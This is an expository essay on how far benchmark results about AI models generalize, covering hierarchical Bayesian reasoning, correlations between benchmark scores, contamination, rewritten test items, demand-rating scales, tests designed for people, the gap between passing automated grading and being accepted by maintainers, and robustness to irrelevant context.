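Two models could each have solved half of all the items in their past families. The first solved nearly all of the items in some families and nearly none in others. A tester could describe its success rates across families with a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts about three quarters of families below 5% or above 95%. The second solved about half of the items in every family. A tester could describe its rates with Beta(10, 10), which puts more than nine families in ten between 30% and 70%. Each model now attempts a family it has not tried before.

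| | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.2 | 20 |
| Chance of solving the first item | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of solving the next item after one success | 1.1/1.2, about 92% | 11/21, about 52% |
| Chance of solving the next item after one failure | 0.1/1.2, about 8% | 10/21, about 48% |
| Chance of solving all of the next ten after one success | about 76% | about 0.6% |

Before the test, the expected rate was 50% for both models. A single success raises the estimate to 92% for the first model but hardly changes it for the second. The second model would have to solve 100 items in a row before the estimate for its next item reached 92%, since (10 + 100)/(20 + 100) equals 1.1/1.2. As the last row shows, the gap is even wider for claims about a whole run of items, and capability claims are usually of this kind.

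The tester can learn α from earlier families instead of being given it. Kemp and colleagues ran their calculation on ten bags of black marbles and ten bags of white ones, with 20 draws from each. After a single black marble from a new bag, the expected share of black marbles in that bag was 0.99. They also ran a version with α fixed at 1 and β at an even split. In this version the earlier bags had no effect, and the expected share was 0.75, which is what the formula gives for one success, (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1).

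People reason in a similar way. In 1983, Richard Nisbett and his colleagues asked people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. The participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but estimated that far fewer were obese. They explained that members of a tribe tend to share a skin color but differ in weight. Kemp and colleagues used this experiment as a test case.

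Kemp and colleagues asked how best to spread 64 draws over a stack of uniform bags, and found that the best plan was two draws from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 marbles from each of two bags shows what is in those two but little about bags in general. One draw from each of 64 bags gives no evidence about uniformity, because no two marbles come from the same bag. So a benchmark with one item from each of many families may give a good estimate of a model's average score, but it can't show whether one success in a family is a good sign for the rest of that family.

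Grue-like rivals also arise among overhypotheses. Twenty bags, each containing only black or only white marbles, fit "each bag is uniform in color" but also "each bag is all black or all white". If the first marble from a new bag is green, a learner who holds the first overhypothesis expects more green marbles, while one who holds the second has no basis for a prediction. Kemp and colleagues accept that every account of induction must start from some prior knowledge, and hope only to move the assumption to a level where it is simple enough to be uncontroversial. Goodman instead relied on the record of past projections.

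### Tests with few results

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that testing an AI agent on a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in some benchmarks, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results to work with. These researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, proposed a hierarchical method much like the one for marbles. It groups items into benchmarks and benchmarks into domains such as coding and reasoning, and estimates everything together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another.

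In the simplest version, a model solves items in domain j with probability pⱼ, and:

logit(pⱼ) = dⱼ, where dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The logit of p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and any value on this scale corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. Here μ is the model's general level, and σ measures how much domains differ. Results in coding are a good guide to reasoning if σ is small, but each domain needs its own tests if σ is large.

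Luettgau and colleagues applied a hierarchical method to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, using 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Averaging over all the items would give about 78%, mainly because there were many more reasoning items. The hierarchical method put the model's overall level halfway between the two domains.

The researchers gave σ a prior with a scale of only 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points for a model that solves about half its items. The two domains turned out to be 37 points apart. With thousands of items, the data easily overrode the prior, and the estimate for each domain depended very little on the other. With ten items in each domain, the assumptions about σ would have mattered, and the method would have pulled the two estimates close together. Two domains also couldn't have shown how much domains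 vary in general, just as two bags couldn't. Luettgau and colleagues defend priors because analysts have to state them openly, so others can criticize them. That is an advantage over hiding the same assumption in an average, but only if someone does criticize them.

Later work supports the general approach. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on a benchmark for agents, and the hierarchical method gave the most stable estimates. As the amount of data varied, its estimates of the effect of extra reasoning changed a quarter as much as those of the next most stable method, which resampled whole groups of results. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that repeated runs often vary more than independent coin tosses would. They added a Beta distribution governed by a single number, κ, which plays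 a role similar to that of α, and the fit improved markedly on both benchmarks they tried.

However, how much we can seem to infer from one result about another can depend on the statistical method. Results from other tasks and models are very useful if a model's success on a task depends mainly on the model's strength and the task's difficulty, but not if it depends on how well that particular model suits that particular task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the effect of this fit between model and task for several benchmarks. A Bayesian method attributed between 1% and 11% of the variation to it, while another method, which makes fewer assumptions about the form of the data, attributed between 40% and 57%. The researchers trust the Bayesian figures more because the data were unevenly spread across models and tasks. Still, a tester who uses other tasks to interpret a handful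 of results should know that the case for doing so could be this sensitive to the choice of method.

### How closely scores go together

The simplest overhypothesis about AI models is that models that do well on one test also do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that this holds for people, and proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, explains it. Such a factor assigns each person one number, chosen to account for as much as possible of what the scores on different tests have in common.

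Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. In March 2024, they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on every pair of the 12 tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, and the four more specific abilities they had expected did not appear as separate factors. A smaller study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), had found three moderately correlated factors (comprehension, language modeling and reasoning) rather than one.

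A correlation of 0.73 is high, but predictions based on it are still imprecise. If a model is one standard deviation above average on one test, the best straight-line guess is that it is 0.73 standard deviations above average on the other. The typical error of this guess is √(1 − 0.73²), or about 0.68, times the error of a guess made without the first score, so knowing that score reduces the typical error by only about a third. Ilić and Gignac also point out that their tests covered a fairly narrow range, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

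Their table of correlations also gives a reason to be cautious about sorting tasks into families by name. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two tests made up of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam. A test of working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to correlated at 0.91 with a set of questions on law, ethics and philosophy. The two mathematics tests had only 51 and 41 items, so chance accounts for part of the low figure, but probably not most of it. "Elementary mathematics" is a well entrenched term for what pupils learn, but it may still be a poor description of what varies together in models.

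### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If benchmark scores are correlated, an evaluator can run a few benchmarks and predict the rest. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) sets out a simple way to do this. It estimates the correlations from models that have already been tested, and treats a new model's scores as one more draw from the same distribution. The evaluator runs a few benchmarks on the new model and fills in the other scores with their expected values given those results. With one benchmark run and one to predict, this is the straight-line prediction described earlier. The method assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which most of the benchmarks don't fit, but this has little effect on the expected values. The predictions depend mainly on the assumption that the new model comes from the same population as the old ones.

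In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), researchers collected agents' scores on 54 performance measures, hid half of each agent's scores, and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was fairly small, at 6.3 percentage points. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Most of the variation in this table is of rank two, so two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark are enough to reproduce it roughly. If a model has the numbers u₁ and u₂ and a benchmark has v₁ and v₂, the predicted score depends on u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The 133 benchmarks therefore measure far fewer than 133 different things.

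Such predictions require results from a good number of earlier models. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) measured how many for models that handle both images and text, predicting scores on each of four benchmarks from scores on 13 or 14 others. With one earlier model to learn from, the method could do little more than repeat that model's score, and the average error was between 11 and 21 points. With the largest number of earlier models, the error fell to between 4 and 10 points, though adding models beyond 64 hardly helped.

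Predictions this accurate can save money on routine tests. An error of six points may not matter to somebody deciding which benchmarks to run first, but it would matter to somebody checking whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Two of the studies also made prediction easier than it would be in practice. The agents in the Harbor study were combinations of a model and the software around it, and the researchers hid scores at random, so scores for very similar agents could remain in view. The vision study also split its models at random, so it could use newer models to predict older ones. An evaluator with a new model has no scores from very similar agents or newer models to work from.

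### When the population of models changes

In the marble example, the new bag came from the same stack as the others, but a new AI model may differ in kind from earlier ones. In late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined whether benchmark scores were still correlated after these models appeared. Krakauer used four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. For each period, he calculated how much of the variation in scores a single factor could explain. This share would be 25% if the four scores were uncorrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

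| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The 64% in the last row comes from only four models, too few to show whether a general factor survived among them or broke up. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real connection between the benchmarks, the first factor reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, gives better evidence. The first factor's share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second, before most reasoning models existed.

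Krakauer attributes this fall to real differences in how developers had begun to build models. He may be right, but seven models is a small sample. The fall could also have happened because scores bunch together as models approach full marks on an old benchmark, and a test that hardly separates the models can't correlate strongly with anything.

He also found that when he pooled the models from all periods, the first factor stayed at 90% or more throughout. This is partly because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, just as older schoolchildren have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies than younger ones. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the figure for five benchmarks dropped from 90% to 77%. An evaluator comparing two models from the same month should therefore expect one benchmark to predict another less well than the pooled figures suggest.

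Goodman's factors of support and specificity conflict when applied to a new reasoning model. An overhypothesis about all language models has the most support, since there are hundreds of these models. One about reasoning models is more specific but has fewer supporting cases. Goodman said that both factors count, but he did not say how to weigh them against each other.

Kemp and colleagues offer a partial remedy in an extended version of their calculation, which lets bags belong to different kinds, each with its own α and β, and infers the number of kinds from the data. From two examples each of four categories, it learned that solid objects with the same name share a shape, while substances with the same name share a material. A similar method could put reasoning models in their own group once their scores stopped fitting the old pattern. But the researcher has to choose in advance how likely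 new kinds are. At the setting Kemp and colleagues used, after 20 bags of a single kind, the chance that the next bag starts a new kind is 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%, before anyone has drawn a marble from it. That seems much too low for AI models, whose developers are paid to come up with something new.

The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* has the same limit in practice, because its predictions are unreliable for a model whose pattern of scores is not close to that of any model in the table. Reynolds says that replication across new levels, such as a new line of systems or a later period, is among the things that can justify a projection. By that standard, a correlation that was predicted in advance and then found in each of several model families supports a projection far better than one calculated from a large table of similar models.

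A tester can also check whether an old overhypothesis holds for a new model. Suppose that earlier models nearly always solved or failed whole families of tasks, as in Beta(0.1, 0.1). She picks ten families and gives the new model two randomly chosen items from each. If the old pattern holds, the two results in a family will match about 92% of the time, so she should see about nine matching pairs. If the new model is more like Beta(10, 10), they will match about 52% of the time, and she should see about five. She would see eight or more matching pairs 96% of the time in the first case and only 7% in the second, so twenty items are enough to tell the two patterns apart fairly reliably. If only five or six pairs match, she can no longer infer from one success that the model will solve the rest of the family, and she will have to test each family that matters to her at length.

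## Extending a score to untested tasks

After testing a model at length on a chosen family of tasks, what a tester may conclude about untested tasks depends on how they differ from the tested ones. The untested tasks may come from the same pool of items, be rewritten versions of those items, belong to a kind the model has never attempted, or form part of someone's paid work. The more they differ from the tested tasks, the less the original score supports conclusions about them and the more the tester needs other evidence.

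### New items from the same pool

Suppose she has a pool of 10,000 items, draws 300 of them at random, and finds that the model solves every one. She can't conclude that the model never fails, but she can put a limit on how often it does. Let p be its failure rate across the pool. The chance of seeing no failures in n random draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants to know how high p could be before a clean result like hers became very unlikely, say no more than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small:

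p ≈ 3/n

For 300 items this is 1%. If the model failed 1% of the pool, she would have had only a 4.9% chance of seeing no failures, and if it failed 2%, the chance would have been about 0.2%. To show in this way that a model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, she would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

The random draw protects her even against rival predicates that she has never thought of. If the model fails every item with a square root, and such items make up 2% of the pool, she would almost certainly have drawn at least one, even if she had never thought about square roots. The same is true of any other group of that size that the model fails. The exception is a group defined by the draw itself, as in "solves the items she drew and fails the rest". No sample could rule out that predicate, but she rejects it because drawing an item changes neither the item nor the model.

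The bound covers only items in the pool, because the tester could never have drawn any others. If the 300 requests for help forging prescriptions, all of which the model refused, were drawn at random from a larger collection in the same style, she can say that the model probably helps with fewer than 1% of that collection. The model might still help with 60% of the requests that ordinary users write, and testing more items of the same sort wouldn't reveal this. Reynolds makes this point about rival descriptions of a model's success, which may agree on every item that a narrow rule can generate.

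Testers often break the conditions for the bound without noticing. If the 300 items were made by putting different numbers into 30 templates, and the model tends to solve or fail a whole template at once, the tester has something closer to 30 draws, and the bound rises to 10%. The physics problems that Chandra and colleagues collected were not drawn at random from theoretical physics. The organizers invited experts they knew, and checkable calculations are easier to find in some fields than in others, so the collection has seven problems in quantum field theory and only two in particle physics. One failure in 50 random draws would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%, but here that bound applies at most to problems that the same kind of recruitment would bring in.

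When this step goes wrong, a second random draw from the pool gives a clearly different score from the first. The tester should then suspect that the first draw wasn't random, or that the developer had tuned the model on the items in it.

### Rewritten and new items

A second draw has the same weakness as the first if answers from the pool leaked into the model's training data, as may have happened with the older algebra problems. Suppose that a share c of the items leaked, that the model reproduces the answer to every leaked item, and that it solves a share q of the others. Then:

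score = c + (1 − c)q

A score of 90% could mean that half the items leaked and the model solves 80% of the rest, or that four fifths leaked and it solves only 50% of the rest. The tester can't tell from the score which is true.

She can, however, alter the old items or write new ones and see whether the score falls. She also needs to allow for difficulty, because the new items may be harder. If the model scores 90% on the old items and 78% on the new ones, and people who have seen neither set also do 8 points worse on the new ones, only about 4 points of the drop need another explanation.

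Some changes to a test affect a model's answers far more than others. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's sexism, racism and moral views. These items have no correct answers, so the researchers counted how often a model gave the same answer after a change. First they reworded every item without changing its meaning, and compared the models with 150 people who answered both versions. Most models were about as consistent as the people, and only four ever fell below the human range. Then they reversed the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. A tester who had tried only rewording would have greatly overestimated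 how stable these answers were.

Small changes to familiar material can also show that a model is repeating a remembered solution. *CORE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly stated the rational root theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve certain equations. But when the researchers swapped the numerator and denominator in a problem, the model followed the same reasoning as before and got the wrong answer.

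In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers falsified technical definitions, sometimes just by deleting a few words, and asked models whether the results were correct. One definition described spare components that stay switched off until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the false version left out those last four words. All the models accepted 69 of the false definitions. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one simpler model rejected. The researchers think the reasoning models filled the gap from their background knowledge. A human expert reading quickly might do the same, so this isn't a sure sign that a model lacks the concept, but it is a good reason not to rely on such a model to proofread a glossary.

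#### Physics problems that nobody had published

The physics results show that the score need not fall much, or at all, on untested tasks. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues published *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, with 57 problems that did not come from public collections. The models of the time left most of the research-level ones unsolved. By October 2026, the best agent tested by Chandra and colleagues had solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems. The two sets differ, so the comparison can't measure progress exactly, but the best agents clearly no longer fail at problems just because they are new.

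Many of the 50 problems are altered items in a strict sense. For each, a contributor took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed some of the conditions so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem concerns black strings in four-dimensional spacetime, while the published paper used five dimensions. A solver has to find or remember the original equations, adapt them to four dimensions and solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day.

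Two of the weaker agents, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is how dependence on a familiar case shows up. The best agent adapted the formulas correctly. It also seems to have memorized much of the literature, since it did nearly as well without internet access. So finding that a model has memorized the sources doesn't show that it can't handle new problems, because remembering a formula is often the first step in adapting it.

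Chandra and colleagues can't exclude every leak, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. They also ran each agent only once per condition. Still, leaks of this sort seem unlikely to account for most of a score of 49 out of 50.

A low score on new problems can be misleading too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of the best agent's correct answers wrong because their own solutions contained subtle mistakes, which the experts found when they checked. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem on a larger scale. Experts regraded answers to leading physics benchmarks and found that the evaluations were broken and that models had come close to the maximum score. New items have been checked less than old ones, so errors in the answer key may explain part of any drop in score.

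*PHYRD* (2026) is a benchmark that lets testers compare a model's performance on old and altered problems. In 63 problems, the model has to derive a published result in theoretical physics. In another 43, it has to work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change, and each problem states what differs from the source. The researchers plan to add dated problems from new research, which would let testers pick problems that appeared after a model's training data ended. Testers would still have to account for the altered problems being harder.

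### New kinds of task

A tester who rewrites an algebra problem gets another algebra problem. To learn whether the model can interpret a lease or plan a delivery route, she needs something that connects these tasks with the ones she has tested. Correlations between benchmark scores help only if other models have already attempted the new task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) connect tasks by how much of each of several abilities they demand, which she can determine from the tasks themselves.

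They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a test item demands of abilities and knowledge such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and understanding other minds. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In one classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and human raters checked a sample of the ratings.

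Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the items. For each scale, they defined a model's ability as the level at which it solves half of the items, excluding items that make higher demands on another scale. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new item makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The item's demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability, so the tester predicts failure and can say why. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues used a statistical method that learns from past results how the ratings combine.

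Two of the scales concern how an item is put together. "Atypicality" records how unusual an item is, which matters because a model may have memorized common ones. "Volume" records how much an item contains. Putting ten easy additions into one question makes it harder without requiring better arithmetic. A model that gets each sum right 99% of the time will get all ten right only about 90% of the time. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

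Zhou and colleagues tested how well the ratings carry over by holding back whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, while fitting their method. They measured its predictions by the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model solved than to one that it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They compared their method with one based on the words in the item and another based on a language model that they had trained to predict success.

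| Items to predict | From demand ratings | From the words used | From a trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings have no advantage over the trained model on familiar tasks, but they gain one as the items become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the method based on words does no better than guessing. A model's average score gives 0.5 in every row because it assigns the same chance of success to every item.

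Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the version published in *Nature*, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That is a good result, but GPT-4o solved 71% of the items in the original study, so always predicting success for it would have been 71% accurate.

#### Ratings as an auxiliary predicate

The ratings can serve as an auxiliary predicate, like the spectroscopic pattern in the steel rods, because the tester can get a rating for an item that no model has attempted. Goodman could have accepted "received a 4 from this rater under this rubric" as a manifest predicate because it describes something that happened, whereas "demands a lot of reasoning" is, strictly speaking, dispositional, since it concerns what a solver would need.

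The ratings are also a better guide than the names of the tasks. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands more. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales.

We have reason to trust the ratings for a new task because they worked on new benchmarks, but this evidence is weaker for the models that matter most now. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks overlapped too little in what they demanded and had too few very hard items to show where the best models fail. Today's models are far stronger than o1 and would fail even fewer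 of these items. To use the method on them, a tester will need harder items first, and she should check that the new task's demands lie within the range she has tested. If a model keeps failing items that were rated as easy for it, the ratings leave out something that the task requires.

### Tests designed for people

Some of the best-known AI benchmarks are exams written for people. When a pupil correctly answers a few questions about a subject, a teacher concludes that the pupil understands it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to explain why this inference works for pupils and when it would work for models.

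They answer that people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku should have eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

To state this precisely, let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f assigns 1 to each piece of text that it treats as a valid use of the concept and 0 to each of the others. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions S a keystone if it is a smallest set such that:

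if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Endless other interpretations also agree with f* on every question in S. The examiner can ignore them only because no person holds them, but a model might. The examination is therefore a sound test of models only if people can also hold every interpretation that models can. Otherwise a model can answer all the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

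#### What the researchers found

To look for such cases, they asked each of seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model got a definition right, the researchers asked it to decide whether something was an example of the concept, to write an example, and to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

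The researchers report failure rates of 0.55 for recognizing examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is double the models' error rate, because guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong and the researchers wanted guessing to count as 1. The models got between a quarter and a third of these questions wrong.

They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether its own output was an example. On the same doubled scale, the average disagreement was 0.22, so models contradicted their earlier answer about one time in nine. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03. A model that later rejects its own error doesn't seem to be consistently applying a single mistaken interpretation. This fits poorly with the formal account, which gives each model one f per concept, but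 it also makes a model's passing an examination an even less certain guide to its performance on untested tasks.

#### Objections

The results depend on the claim that a person who can define a concept can also use it. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this on the grounds that students pass examinations by memorizing definitions and standard problems, without deep understanding. Anyone who has taught will probably agree. Mancoridis and colleagues answer a related worry, that their tasks might be too hard for people as well, with examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make. People's scores on the same tasks would have been much better evidence.

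A single definition is also a weak test, so the researchers ran a simulation in which a model passed only if it defined a concept and classified several examples correctly. This stricter requirement improved later performance only modestly. But the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time.

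*CORE* gives further evidence of a gap between stating and using a concept, at least in models of that period. When models that had failed a mathematics exercise were asked to describe the concept involved, they did so accurately in most cases. All seven models in the main potemkin experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates are no guide to current models. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on those rates. An examiner who gives a model a test designed for humans still needs a reason to think the test would catch the mistakes the model might make.

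#### When questionnaires put models in the wrong order

Jung and colleagues checked tests designed for humans directly against models' behavior. A person's score on the sexism questionnaire is some guide to how they will treat female job applicants. For models, the researchers compared each model's score with the language it used in reference letters for men and women. They also compared scores on the racism questionnaire with the neighborhoods the models recommended to Black and white users, and scores on moral values with the advice the models gave about everyday dilemmas.

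The scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (rank correlation 0.47). But the scores correlated only weakly or negatively with the models' behavior. On sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet it filled its letters for women with words about warmth and kindness, which can count against an applicant for a senior job.

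The comparison covered only 16 models and one task for each questionnaire, so the weak results don't prove that the questionnaires are useless. With so few models, chance could easily produce a rank correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction. But anyone who wants to use the scores to choose a model needs a clear positive correlation, and there was none. One plausible reason is that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

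The questionnaires may agree because models have a general habit of answering in a certain way. *ActTraitBench* (2026) describes earlier findings that models tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, even when two statements conflict. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. A strong common component would make many questionnaires agree even if none of them predicted behavior well.

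*AI Psychometrics* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion. It reports that responses from four older models, two GPT and two LLaMA, met its standards for predictive and external validity. Human questionnaires may well work for some purposes, then. The study by Jung and colleagues is more relevant evidence for reference letters, housing and moral advice because it examined those outputs.

### From a benchmark to paid work

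Developers often move from benchmark results to claims about work when they release a model. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims efficiency gains in "real knowledge-work tasks" and supports this with simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The previous model needed about 75 minutes for each task and scored 65.7%, while the new one needed about 40 and scored 72.6%. These figures are good evidence that the new model is faster and better at the benchmark's tasks, but they don't establish whether an employer would accept the finished work.

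METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied that question for programming using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from twelve public Python software projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), which an automatic grader then tests. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes most of these tasks as simple bug fixes in well-known projects and warns that models may have seen some of them in training.

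In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a request to add a patch to a project, and merging it means accepting it.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR allowed for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

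After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or for not following the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere, and some did not fix the bug at all.

Unlike in the earlier cases, the model did nothing new here. The maintainers judged the same patches that the grader had passed. "Passes the tests" and "is acceptable to a maintainer" are both manifest predicates, and some patches that people had already examined satisfied the first but not the second. Drawing more items or rewriting them would not have revealed this gap, because the automatic grader would have scored them by the same standard.

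METR cautions that the result doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because they had one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments on a patch and revise it. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may be quite different today. The study also gives only weak evidence on whether the gap was growing, since that result depended on which models METR included.

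The physics problems also differ from a physicist's work because they supply details that she would normally have to choose herself. Graders need answers that a computer can check, so Chandra and colleagues often had to add to the experts' questions. One expert had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light in a solid. Chandra and colleagues added a formula for the material and values for the mass, speed and other quantities, and asked for two numbers. They say that, in their experience, a good researcher who finds a problem too hard will look for a simpler one that is just as interesting, and that current agents are not good at this. They offer this as an impression rather than a measurement, and scores on ready-made problems could not show whether it is correct.

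A firm that wants to know how a model would perform on its actual work could have the model do, say, 100 jobs drawn at random from last month's. The firm's usual reviewers would then judge the results alongside its employees' work, without knowing which was which. If they accepted all 100 of the model's results, the 3/n bound would put the model's rejection rate on last month's jobs at no more than about 3%. Reynolds observes that a local study like this may bypass the benchmark rather than extend it. The benchmark score may have persuaded the firm to run the trial, but the firm would not need the score to interpret the result.

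## Extending a score to untested settings

A firm that tests a model on 100 of last month's jobs has to write the instructions, decide which tools the model may use and set a time limit. The result describes the model under those conditions. If the firm later runs the model with a different database, or in the middle of a long conversation, it extends the result once more, even though the model and the kind of job are the same.

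Goodman's word "suitable" raises the same issue. A rod that stays straight under a fingertip may bend under a hydraulic press, so we can't tell which tests would count for or against calling it flexible until the metallurgist specifies a force and a temperature.

"This model can fix software bugs" is just as incomplete, because it doesn't specify the conditions. Harding and Sharadin take such a claim to mean that the model can do so under at least one set of conditions. One set in which it reliably succeeds would then establish the claim, and failures elsewhere couldn't refute it. If the claim covers all conditions, no one could finish testing it, and one bad setting would refute it. Most buyers mean something in between, such as that the model can fix bugs under the conditions in their own office. They can test that by sampling, but only after they have described those conditions. Reynolds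 would have them record the instructions, the tools, the scorer and the settings that control how the model picks its words. Results from two studies of "the same system" can't always be combined, since the researchers may have run it in incompatible ways.

### Text that has nothing to do with the question

In ordinary use, a model often receives a question along with earlier messages, search results or program files. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether irrelevant text affects the answer. They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and put about 20,000 characters of nonsense words before each question. Eight models each answered every question 20 times without the nonsense words and 20 times with them, using ten different nonsense passages.

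Reynolds calculates that the median net change in average score across the 32 model-benchmark combinations was 0.0068, less than one percentage point. But the median item-level change, which counts gains and losses without letting them cancel out, was 0.0678, or nearly seven points.

| Question | Correct without extra text | Correct with extra text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | −40 |
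| B | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| D | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| **Average** | **60%** | **60%** | **0** |

The average stays at 60% because the gain on B cancels the loss on A, but accuracy on individual questions changes by 20 points on average. Accuracy on question D doesn't change, and the model nearly always gets it wrong, so a stable result isn't necessarily a good one.

Some of the seven points is due to chance, since two sets of 20 runs would differ a little even under identical conditions. After subtracting an estimate of this noise, Zhang and colleagues found a median of about four points. Most of the movement came from a minority of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points overall but 26 points on the tenth of the questions where its score fell most. GPT-5.5 was steadier, losing at most about 12 points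 on the worst-affected tenth of any benchmark.

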